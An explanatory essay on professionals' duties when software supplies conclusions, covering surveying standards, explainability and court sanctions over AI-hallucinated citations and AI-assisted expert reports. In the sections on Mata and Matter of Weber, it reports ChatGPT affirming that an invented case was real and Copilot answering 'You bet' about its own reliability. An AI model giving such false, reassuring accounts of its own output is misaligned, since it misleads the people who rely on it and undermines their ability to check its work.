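# How professionals explain and answer for machine conclusions to clients, courts and patients

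## What a professional owes when a machine supplied the conclusion

Lawyers, doctors, lenders, surveyors and expert witnesses are paid to give conclusions to people who cannot easily check them. Software now supplies a growing share of those conclusions. It marks a shadow on a scan, drafts a legal argument or turns a payment history into a score, and the professional passes the result on. Courts, regulators and professional bodies still mostly hold professionals responsible for these conclusions, but the professional may know little more than the client about how the software reached them.

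Three invented cases help to distinguish the duties. A radiologist's software draws a box round a spot on a patient's lung and rates it suspicious. A lawyer's chatbot writes a memo concluding that a client can still sue, and cites four court decisions in support. A credit officer's software gives a loan applicant a score of 540, and the bank refuses anyone below 580. Each professional passes the result on, and the patient, the client and the applicant all ask why.

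The patient may want to know whether the radiologist looked at the scan or only at the box, which concerns the obligation to verify. The client may suspect that nobody at the firm wrote the memo, which concerns the obligation to disclose the machine's part in the work. The applicant wants to know what in her finances led to the refusal, and the bank's obligation is to give reasons. If a surgeon cuts out a harmless spot, or the deadline for suing had in fact passed, somebody has to answer for the harm. A person has an explanation duty when law, a contract or a professional rule obliges them to give the reasons for a conclusion and to take questions about those reasons.

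A professional can meet some of these obligations and fail to meet others. The lawyer can tell the client about the chatbot but never open the four cases. The radiologist can study the scan carefully but not mention the software. An insurer can pay compensation without anyone giving a reason.

Surveyors, who inspect and value land and buildings, have all four duties in one code. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the professional standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. A surveyor who uses an AI output must decide whether it is reliable and record the decision in writing, with the assumptions behind it, each concern and the reason for it, and a conclusion on whether the output is fit for its purpose. The firm must tell clients in writing, beforehand,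 when and why it will use AI, and must supply written information about the system on request. A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output. That acceptance is a sign-off, which means that a named person adopts an output and becomes answerable for it, whether or not they examined it. The duties apply only where the output has a "material impact" on the service. This covers a document summary on which the surveyor then relies, but presumably not an email that AI has only tidied up.

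### Why the obligations exist

The legal scholar Claudia Haupt's account of professional advice, in *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), explains most of this. She describes advice as worth having because the professional knows things the client does not. The same gap leaves the client unable to tell good advice from bad, so the client has to trust the professional, and the law attaches conditions to that trust. The state licenses advisers before they give any advice. During the relationship, the adviser owes the client fiduciary duties of care (to act competently and diligently) and loyalty (to act in the client's interest). If the advice causes harm, the client can sue for malpractice, and the court compares what the adviser did with the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent member of the profession.

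Haupt's account of doctors and patients also applies easily to lawyers, but it fits credit officers badly because they work for the bank and owe the applicant no loyalty. Applicants therefore have to rely mainly on legislation for any explanation.

Haupt also distinguishes information from knowledge. A medical website can list every condition that causes a cough, but the patient still needs someone to interpret the list and apply it to her case. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*, similarly argue for RICS that an AI output becomes advice only when a professional interprets it and takes responsibility for it. RICS, as a professional body, has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the paper's example is fair. An AI system can summarise a lease in seconds and miss how an unusual break clause, which lets one side end the lease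 early, affects a particular client.

Older decision software applied published clinical guidelines, so a doctor who wanted to know why it recommended a treatment could read the guideline. A machine learning system learns its own patterns from large amounts of data, and there is no equivalent text to read. Haupt observes that the main gap in knowledge is then between the AI and the client. The professional now shares some of the client's lack of knowledge. Haupt therefore doubts the value of supervision by someone without the skills for it, and gives the example of a licensed physician who knows nothing about technology but must oversee an AI system.

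Clients should get reasons as well as good results, because without reasons they can only accept or refuse a conclusion. Menon, Omar and colleagues, in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (2024), draw on the history of informed consent in medicine to argue that an explanation recognises the dignity of the person affected by a decision and can give that person material for an appeal. An applicant who learns that a missed payment in March lowered her score can produce a statement showing that she paid. The lawyer's client, on hearing that his whole claim depends on a disputed reading of one case, may decide not to spend money on it.

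### Three kinds of explanation

A professional who tries to give reasons for a machine's conclusion may be offering any of three quite different things. A model-level explanation is an account of how the system works in general and how often it errs. A case-level explanation is an account of why it gave this result for this person or question. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, use the words "global" and "local" for much the same division, and describe tools of both sorts. A partial dependence plot is global: it charts how a system's predictions change across a whole dataset as one input, such as age, goes up or down. The method known as SHAP is local. It takes the prediction for one individual, compares it with the average prediction, and divides the difference among the inputs:

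individual prediction = average prediction + the sum of each input's contribution

Suppose the average score at the credit officer's bank is 640. The applicant's 540 is 100 points lower, and SHAP might attribute −70 points to missed payments, −45 to a short credit history and +15 to income. This breakdown seems to give the applicant the explanation they asked for.

The explanation that accompanies a machine's conclusion may not show exactly how the machine reached it. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a second program works out a plausible but approximate account of the first from its inputs and outputs. Hatherley and colleagues report the critics' case, including a study in which such tools generated reassuring explanations for untrained models. A heat map on a lung scan marks the area that counted most but doesn't show what about that area mattered, so the radiologist tends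 to fill in whatever she would have noticed herself.

Hatherley and colleagues defend these tools anyway, partly because human experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgement. Menon and colleagues likewise note that a doctor's account of a treatment plan can be partly a story the doctor fits to the decision afterwards. This seems right, and it usefully lowers the standard for machine explanations, because clients have never had a faithful record of an expert's reasoning, only an account they could question. It is less clear whether a machine's explanation makes the expert any better at questioning the machine. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect, though Hatherley and colleagues cite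 a chest X-ray study in which highlighted images did help.

The client needs a professional justification, meaning the professional's own reasons for accepting the system's answer, because even a perfect account of how the system reached that answer would not show that it is true. Those reasons may rest on evidence that has nothing to do with the machine.

The three people in the example show that a professional can have one of these kinds of explanation without the others, and that a system's opacity matters least when its conclusion is easy to check independently. The lawyer doesn't know how the chatbot works or why it chose those four decisions, but once he has read them he can justify the conclusion as well as if he had found them himself. The radiologist has an explanation of sorts for this case in the highlighted box and may have no figures on how often the software errs in patients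 like hers, but she can look at the scan or order a biopsy. The credit officer may have excellent figures on the score's general accuracy and a SHAP breakdown as well, yet she is the worst placed of the three, because the score forecasts whether someone will repay and she can't look that up.

Under the RICS standard, a firm must describe on request the type of system, its basic workings and limitations, the enquiries the firm made before using it, how the firm manages the risks, and its decisions about the reliability of the output. The firm must therefore explain the model in general terms and justify its own use of it, but nothing on the list requires it to explain why the system valued a particular house at a particular figure. Pullinger and Rowlands concede elsewhere in the standard that AI outputs may not always be fully explainable.

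### Oversight at the two ends of a workflow

What a professional can explain depends a good deal on when people were paying attention. Long before the applicant appears, managers at the bank decide that staff may rely on the score alone for small loans but use it only as advice for large ones. They choose which records the system may use, run it on last year's applications, and compare its results with what the borrowers later did. When an application comes in, the system returns a score of 540, the credit officer reads the file and approves the refusal, and the bank sends a letter.

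The managers' work is start-of-workflow oversight, in which people decide in advance what the machine may do, what data it may use, what limits apply and how to test it. The credit officer's reading of the file is end-of-workflow oversight, in which a person checks, corrects or approves a machine's finished output before or after it takes effect.

Surveyors must do both. At the start, a RICS firm has to record why AI is the right tool for the task, question the supplier in writing, record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, and keep a register of risks that it reviews at least every quarter. At the end, it must make the written decision on reliability. For automated or high-volume work, though, Pullinger and Rowlands accept that scrutinising every output is generally neither necessary nor proportionate. The firm instead checks random samples at regular intervals, but it remains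 accountable for every output. A client can therefore hold the firm to a valuation that no surveyor has examined, and the firm will have to explain it mostly from the work done at the start.

Two recurring failures strain oversight at the end of a workflow, one in the person checking and the other in the machine's output. Automation bias is the checker's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place. A checker can catch it by going to the original source.

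### Reliability against explanation

A serious objection to requiring explanations is that they are a poor guide to what works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it works, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain, yet patients benefited from both. Some of medicine's worst episodes, meanwhile, had excellent explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because of a persuasive theory about how breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this argument, a professional should ask whether a system has proved reliable, because choosing a less accurate system for its explanations means missing more tumours.

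Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses the term Validation View for the position that a clinician is justified in using an AI system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View also requires that the clinician can get an explanation of why the system produced the output. Haupt worries that people may be holding AI to a higher standard than ordinary clinical practice, where custom can shield a doctor from liability for a treatment that nobody can fully explain.

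The comparison with drugs is weaker than it seems. A psychiatrist who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she prescribes it to a particular patient: he has had two manic episodes, another drug failed, and his kidneys are sound. A credit officer who can only repeat that the score is accurate has no comparable professional justification.

Average reliability also does not tell an individual whether the conclusion about her is correct. Suppose the bank's score is right for 95 applicants in 100. Among 10,000 applicants it is wrong for about 500, and the bank can offer them the same assurance it offers the other 9,500. That accuracy is a good reason for the bank to use the score, but an applicant cannot tell from it which group she is in. An explanation of her own case, even a rough one, might show her that the system has somebody else's debts on her file.

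Experts also need to see what influenced a machine's conclusion. One neural network, which predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than competing models, rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the general population. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved lives. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home would have made a terrible mistake, but seeing that asthma had lowered the risk estimate would have made the doctor suspicious.

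Holm describes an opaque system that ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than a smaller one. Holm thinks this is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, but accepts that in other cases a doctor may defer to a system simply because it has proved accurate. The example is perhaps not clear-cut, because much of what the woman needs is the odds under each option and some idea of how each would affect her life, and a well-tested opaque system could supply the odds. But if she has reason to think she differs from the patients in the tests, the system's overall accuracy will not help her.

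Blackman's review of the published arguments for and against requiring explainability in medicine found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against unexplained medical AI in general. Much therefore depends on whether someone with independent evidence can check the output before it affects anyone. This should be easiest for a lawyer with a chatbot's memo, who can look up the cited cases in the law reports.

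## Lawyers who file what a chatbot wrote

On 20 June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practises alone in New York, filed a brief that cited sixty cases, fourteen of which did not exist. The brief asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claims against his client, Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that the toy company Flycatcher was suing for trademark infringement and for encouraging the sale of stolen goods.

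### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Judge Failla set out what happened next in the opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, noticed the problem first. Two days after the filing, he emailed Feldman a list of the faulty citations, which included real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and tell the court why. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive database subscription and could not verify some of his citations, and he asked MacMull to check the corrected version. MacMull refused and wrote to the judge on 26 June.

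Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His reply came a day late, likened his duties to those of the scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal, and contained another false citation. Trying to show that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case about invented citations, Feldman attributed to that decision a sentence its judge never wrote. The sentence came from an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website.

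In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, Feldman asked to file a further brief. It cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, a case that does not exist. Earlier in the lawsuit, he had correctly cited a real and relevant *Himmelstein* case with a different opponent.

At the hearing on 22 August 2025, the judge put Feldman under oath and asked how the errors had got into his brief. He said he had gathered cases from old folders, Google Scholar and vLex, a research service with some AI features, then run the brief through three rounds of AI review. At one point he suggested that AI had invented the cases, and at another that the automated checking had introduced errors into correct citations. He admitted that he had not fully checked them himself. A bar association library offered free access to Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases of court decisions, but he said he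 had not had time to go. When the judge said that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to fourteen out of sixty.

On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence and only the amount of damages remained to be settled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that Affable can presumably sue Feldman for malpractice. Such a suit may not be easy to win, since a client who sues over a lost case generally has to show that a competent lawyer would have got a better result.

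On 9 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the judge ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 within 30 days for the cost of exposing the errors. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59. The judge accepted his rate of $575 an hour but cut the fees by 10 per cent, largely because a lawyer in solo practice had limited means to pay.

### Rule 11 and bad faith

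Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to the court, whether a lawyer or a person without one, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and an invented decision does not count as existing law.

The courts had applied the rule to chatbots well before Feldman's brief. In 2023, two lawyers for a man who was suing an airline filed decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The court's summary of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) records that he also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge they had falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still ensure that what they file is accurate. In *Park v. Kim*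 (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model conduct rules most states have adapted, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It applies the ordinary duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision to generative AI, and says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task.

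A judge in the New York federal courts who raises a Rule 11 violation on her own initiative has to find subjective bad faith, not just carelessness. Failla relied on conscious avoidance, which covers a person who knows that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids finding out, so she did not need to find that Feldman knew each case was fake. Her finding seems strongest for the second and third filings, because by then she had told him about the risk herself. She had less evidence for the first brief, though Feldman had admitted to MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations and that he had accepted their suggestions anyway.

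Before ending a case as punishment, a judge considers whether the misconduct was deliberate, how much it harmed others, whether it formed a pattern, whether anyone corrected it and whether it is likely to recur. All of these factors went against Feldman, and the judge gave heavy weight to the pattern of misconduct.

The penalty is still hard to defend as fair to Affable. Rule 11 forbids a judge to fine a represented client for its lawyer's unfounded legal arguments, yet Affable lost its entire defence. Failla relied on the rule, the court's inherent powers and a 1962 Supreme Court decision that binds clients to what their lawyers do. The other side needed some protection from a lawyer who would not stop, but nothing in the opinion suggests that Affable could have detected the fakes, and its penalty was far more severe than a small firm's fine would have been.

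### An account of how the brief came about

Supplying correct citations in June would not have been enough to save Feldman, because the judge also wanted to know how the wrong ones had got there. Other judges have asked the same question. In a case involving the company IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania told the company to confirm the sources of its citation errors or show why it should not be sanctioned.

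In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, decided in April 2026, a magistrate judge in Manhattan criticized a lawyer's explanation of her filings as too general. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints much of the decision. Tricia Lindsay had signed two briefs containing several invented cases, and the judge ordered her to describe completely and in detail how she had drafted both. She replied that she follows a structured and diligent process, and described what she typically does, including checking every citation by hand against a legal database. She blamed typing errors, misread secondary sources and the limits of database searches. The judge called these "airy generalities". Checking the citations by hand would have exposed the fakes at once, so she could not have done it.

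He then worked out the source of the cases by elimination. No established research platform was known to supply invented cases, and Lindsay swore that nobody had helped her. The remaining possibilities were that a person had made the cases up deliberately or that an AI system had produced them, and he found that it was AI. Lindsay later suggested that AI features in Lexis might have been responsible, but she did not say which features or how. The judge treated her failure to describe the process and two more filings with false citations as further evidence of bad faith, and fined her $2,500.

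The judge wanted to know which software Lindsay had used, who had written what and which checks she had made. Any lawyer who keeps reasonable notes could answer those questions. Nobody asked her how a language model chooses its next word, so the chatbot's opacity, which creates difficulties for a credit officer, was no obstacle here. The questions start only when someone finds a fake citation, so a lawyer who files correct citations after a sloppy process may never have to explain anything.

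Candour seems to help, but the penalties are too uneven to show by how much. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in Brooklyn a week before the Flycatcher fee award, defence counsel admitted that he had used AI to find cases and had not checked them. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that the judge found a violation of Rule 11 but only warned the lawyer. The result also reflected a lower judge's earlier decision to give only a warning. Yet an Illinois bankruptcy court imposed a $5,500 penalty over one brief with four invented cases. That was more than twice what Lindsay paid, although Lindsay's case involved two briefs and a great deal of evasion. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, in which the majority only reminded counsel to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

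### Machines that check machines

Failla held that Feldman had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read. His three rounds of AI review made no difference, she held, even if she believed everything he said about his method.

One of the lawyers in *Mata* had tried to check a case ChatGPT gave him by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. A chatbot without access to a database of decisions cannot check its answer, and it produces the reassurance the same way it produced the fake case. Asking it to repair a faulty brief carries the same risk. Corrections that lawyers make in a hurry can also contain errors. According to Troutman Amin's *BUSTED* (2026), a defence lawyer in *Whitfield v. Prime Agency* apologised for six inaccurate citations, said he had filed the wrong draft, and then filed a revised brief with another false citation.

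AI editing can introduce errors into a brief even when the underlying research is sound. Two partners at a Maryland firm told a judge that they had found their cases in Westlaw and used a closed AI system only to edit the text, and that the editing had introduced the errors. The firm no longer uses the tool on documents with citations, according to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026). Lawyers therefore need to check a document after the last AI edit.

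Software companies now sell dedicated citation checkers, among them CiteSentinel, which flags cases and statutes that may not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explore similar tools for judges. A program that looks up each citation in a real collection of judgments is much better than a second chatbot, because it brings in independent evidence. How much it would catch depends on the kind of error. LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, classified 3,609 errors in filings, and Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives the results:

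| Type of error | Share | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Looking up the citation |
| Real case, wrongly described | 26% | Reading the decision |
| False quotation | 20% | Searching the decision for the words |

Software could find most of the first and third kinds and might flag some of the second. But the two sides often dispute whether a decision supports an argument, and the lawyer has to defend the reading. Lawyers would be sensible to run a checker and then read the cases themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require verification in filings that authorities exist and that the citations to them are accurate.

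### Who else has to check

In *Mata* one lawyer did the research and another signed the papers without checking it, and the judge punished both of them and their firm. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports that a New York court also imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm in 2026. Blaming a subordinate has not worked well. In the IBSpot case one lawyer admitted her wrongful reliance and fired the firm's junior attorney, but she and a second lawyer still had to answer to the judge. Under Opinion 512, managers should have set a policy on AI and trained their staff before anyone began drafting.

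Local counsel are in a more awkward position. A lawyer from outside the area often needs a colleague admitted to the local court, and that colleague may do little except sign. A Mississippi dispute over legal fees had such lawyers on both sides, and both sides had cited invented cases in their filings. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that one lawyer on each side had used AI without verifying the results, and that the other two had signed electronically without reviewing the filings. The judge held the signers responsible too, calling the case a prime example of the danger of serving as a "rubberstamp". The fines ranged from $1,000 to $3,500.

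National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a lawyer in the *LiveVideo* litigation in Manhattan who let other people use his electronic filing account to sign and file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained a chatbot's line offering a more coherent version of the text. The court held that a lawyer cannot delegate his Rule 11 duties.

Courts also rely on opposing lawyers to catch fake citations. MacMull found Feldman's and believed professional ethics obliged him to report them. Feldman later objected that this work had been unnecessary. According to National Law Review, the judge answered that courts depend on lawyers to point out their opponents' faulty citations, and that MacMull had saved her a good deal of time. In an appeal that New York State courts decided in 2026, the opponent likewise identified six cases that did not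 exist.

An opponent who misses invented quotations or cases can lose money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief full of invented quotations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not alerted the court to them. That seems fair, since lawyers should look up the authorities behind an argument before answering it. The larger danger is that neither side notices and an invented case ends up in genuine legal documents, where the next reader has more reason to trust it. Mixon (2026) discusses this in *Citation Laundering*, written after a California dog custody dispute that ended in $5,000 of sanctions.

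Still, an opponent is an unreliable safeguard. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no access to legal databases, and MacMull's bill suggests how much work a determined adversary can create.

### England after *Ayinde*

The leading English judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, dates from June 2025 and covers two cases. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. In the second, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done using AI, and the court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer should depend on a client for the accuracy of legal citations.

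The barrister denied using AI and said she kept her own collection of cases. The judges reasoned, much as the magistrate in *Jimenez-Fogarty* later did, that she had either put in fake cases deliberately or used AI and given an untrue account of it. Either was enough to justify proceedings for contempt of court, but the judges decided not to begin any, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. In the earlier costs ruling, a judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

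English judges, who have no equivalent of Rule 11's certificate, use their power to supervise the lawyers who appear before them. They can also order costs, refer lawyers to the professional regulators and, in the worst cases, begin contempt proceedings or refer them to the police. *Ayinde* goes further than *Flycatcher* on supervision by calling on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against misuse, and by warning that courts in later cases will ask whether they did.

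The problem has continued despite the warning. In November 2025, in *UK and R (Munir)*, the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration and other appeals, referred a lawyer to the regulator over one invented case and four misrepresented ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of those cases, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

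### What the client is owed

Under Opinion 512, American lawyers have no general duty to tell clients that they use AI, whereas RICS requires surveyors to tell clients in writing before they use it. Lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks, and must raise the subject themselves if the engagement terms require it or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as whether to settle. They also need the client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that may learn from it, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent using the tool and checking its output, but not for the time it saved.

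A client cannot waive a lawyer's duty to the court. A client may accept a cheap, unchecked memo for private use, but a lawyer may not file unchecked work, even if the client consents or did the research. Lawyers must also correct a false statement of law made to a court, even when the correction hurts the client's case.

A 2018 ABA opinion requires lawyers to tell a current client about any material error they have made, and a brief full of invented cases would usually count as one. The judge in *Mata* ordered a letter informing the client. Clients with some bargaining power can also ask at the start how the firm uses AI and who checks the citations. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes how even a very large law firm paid over $55,000 of its opponents' fees after one of its lawyers filed fabricated quotations and then asked the court to reconsider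 in a motion containing more of them.

### What the case counts can tell us

Most published figures come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has compiled since 2023. It had 712 entries in December 2025, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 1,352 by spring 2026. Charlotin later gave AFP a figure of 1,600, reported in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*.

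People without lawyers account for most of the American cases. Legal Reader, citing the database, reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025, and LawDistrict puts the self-represented share at 60 per cent. If that share holds for the half-year, about 340 of the 574 cases involved people representing themselves. The other 230 or so mostly involved lawyers, with perhaps a few expert witnesses who cited invented references. Someone who represents herself must also make a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11, but she has no professional training and no licence to lose, and she may have used a chatbot because she could not afford anything else. Counting her case together with Feldman's therefore gives a poor picture of both.

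The trend is uncertain too. LawDistrict projected 1,200 to 1,300 American cases by the end of 2026. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research that found the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. Both could be right if the first quarter was exceptionally busy, although the projection then looks too high.

None of these figures is an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and get right. Charlotin also includes a case, with some exceptions, only when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and he says that fake citations in general must be more numerous. He invites readers to send him cases, but he may never see a decision that nobody notices or publishes.

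Suppose that lawyers in one state file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, that 50 contain invented cases and that courts expose 20 of them. The next year lawyers file 200,000, of which 60 contain invented cases, and courts, now more alert, expose 40. The database's count would double, even though the share of briefs containing invented cases fell from one in 2,000 to about one in 3,300.

The Daily Record cites Stanford research in which general chatbots hallucinated in up to 88 per cent of answers to specific legal questions, and specialised tools in about 17 per cent. Those tests used models that are now out of date, and they measured the software's output before any lawyer had reviewed it. Measuring how often lawyers file fake citations would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

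## Expert witnesses who cannot explain their software

Courts hear expert witnesses because judges and juries lack the knowledge to work out things like lost profits. A judge can look up a lawyer's citation, but an accountant's estimate of lost profits is much harder to check. If the accountant took the figure from a machine and cannot explain it, the court has nobody else to ask how it was reached.

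In a federal civil case, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally requires an expert hired for the lawsuit to prepare and sign a written report. The report must contain every opinion the expert will give, the basis and reasons for each, and the facts or data the expert considered. The other side can then question the expert under oath, usually once before the trial and again in court.

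Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs whether the court should hear the expert at all. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted the current text in a 2026 opinion. The side calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the court, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. (A proposed Rule 707 would set similar tests for machine output that a party offers without an expert.)

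Federal judges assess the reliability of expert testimony under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They consider whether the expert's method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs and whether the field generally accepts it, but a method need not satisfy all four criteria. New York's state courts still use the older *Frye* test, which depends on general acceptance. Even when testimony passes the relevant test, a judge may find it unpersuasive and give it no weight.

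### Three Copilot answers in *Matter of Weber*

When Michael Weber died in 2003, he left a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust owned a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas and sold it in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen claimed his aunt should have sold it years earlier, and he hired Charles Ranson, at $770 an hour, to work out what the delay had cost him.

In *Matter of Weber*, Ranson, an expert witness, wrote a one-page supplementary report in the middle of the hearing. He supposed that an early sale would have left $250,000 to invest and estimated how much it would have grown in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, a mutual fund. He had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. According to Schopf (2024), he could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it relied on or explain how it worked. He insisted that his field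 generally accepts such tools for drafting expert reports, but could not name a publication that supported him.

Judge Schopf then used a court computer to ask Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021. It returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. On two other court computers, Copilot returned $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

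The test shows that Copilot did not give repeatable answers. The fund's past returns are fixed, so at most one of the three figures can be exactly right. A spreadsheet with the same inputs would have produced the same total on every machine. But the answers were only about $2,800 apart, or 0.3 per cent, and Schopf accepted that the variation was not large. He did not compare them with a correct figure, which someone could have calculated from the fund's published returns. All three may have been far off, and even identical answers could have shared a mistake about fees. The test also shows little about Ranson's own cross-check, because nobody knows what he asked.

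Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It advised having experts verify them, which he took as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. That is weak evidence, because Copilot had answered "You bet" when he simply asked whether it was reliable.

Ranson's evidence would have failed even if he had not used Copilot. He calculated damages from 2004, although the trust did not get the property until 2008. His supplementary report ignored the $485,000 from the actual sale, and he decided that the analysis he called the industry standard cost too much, so he skipped it. Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) describes his damages opinions as Copilot's work and says the court excluded them. But the judgment describes his use of Copilot as a cross-check, and Schopf admitted both of Ranson's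 reports before deciding that he could not believe them.

Schopf nevertheless held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. He contrasted Ranson's testimony with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court accepted DNA software in 2022. Experts in that case had explained the software's formulas at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

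The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, thinks the ordinary duty to show one's work was enough. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to disclose it so that the other side can check the assumptions, and an expert who asks a chatbot for a valuation should disclose the queries for the same reason. This seems right for Ranson, who would have had much the same problem if he had used a spreadsheet and lost it. A separate hearing is more useful for software like that in *Wakefield*, where a lawyer could not easily test the method by questioning the witness.

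### A 172-page report in 72 hours

Celsius Network, a company that took cryptocurrency deposits and lent them out, went bankrupt in July 2022. A proposed settlement valued CEL, the token Celsius had issued, at $0.25. Otis Davis, a creditor without a lawyer, wanted at least $0.81, the market price on the day of the bankruptcy filing, and called Hussein Faraj as his valuation expert.

*In re Celsius Network LLC* (2023), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, records the cross-examination of Faraj, an expert witness who had directed an AI system to write his report. The 172-page report took no more than 72 hours to generate. Faraj said that a human author would have needed over 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive report, and agreed that nobody could prepare such a report in 72 hours without introducing errors. One 92-word paragraph appeared twice, and some of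 the trading dates were wrong. Faraj had not looked at the underlying material for any of the sources cited, and did not know what his team had done to review it.

Judge Martin Glenn excluded the report under Rule 702. It cited almost no facts or data for most of its claims, no standards had controlled the AI that wrote it, and Faraj's peers had not tested the valuation method he had developed.

Faraj exercised some start-of-workflow oversight by choosing the method and guiding the drafting, but this could not ensure that the finished text was accurate. The report at times treated governance rights, which let token holders vote on how a network is run, as an important consideration, yet CEL never carried any. Faraj had read the report, which took him longer than generating it, but to catch this error he would have had to compare the text with material about CEL. Better preparation, with a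 fixed set of documents and trial valuations of other tokens, would probably have reduced the errors. It could not have replaced end-of-workflow oversight, because Rule 702 requires that the particular opinion rest on sufficient facts.

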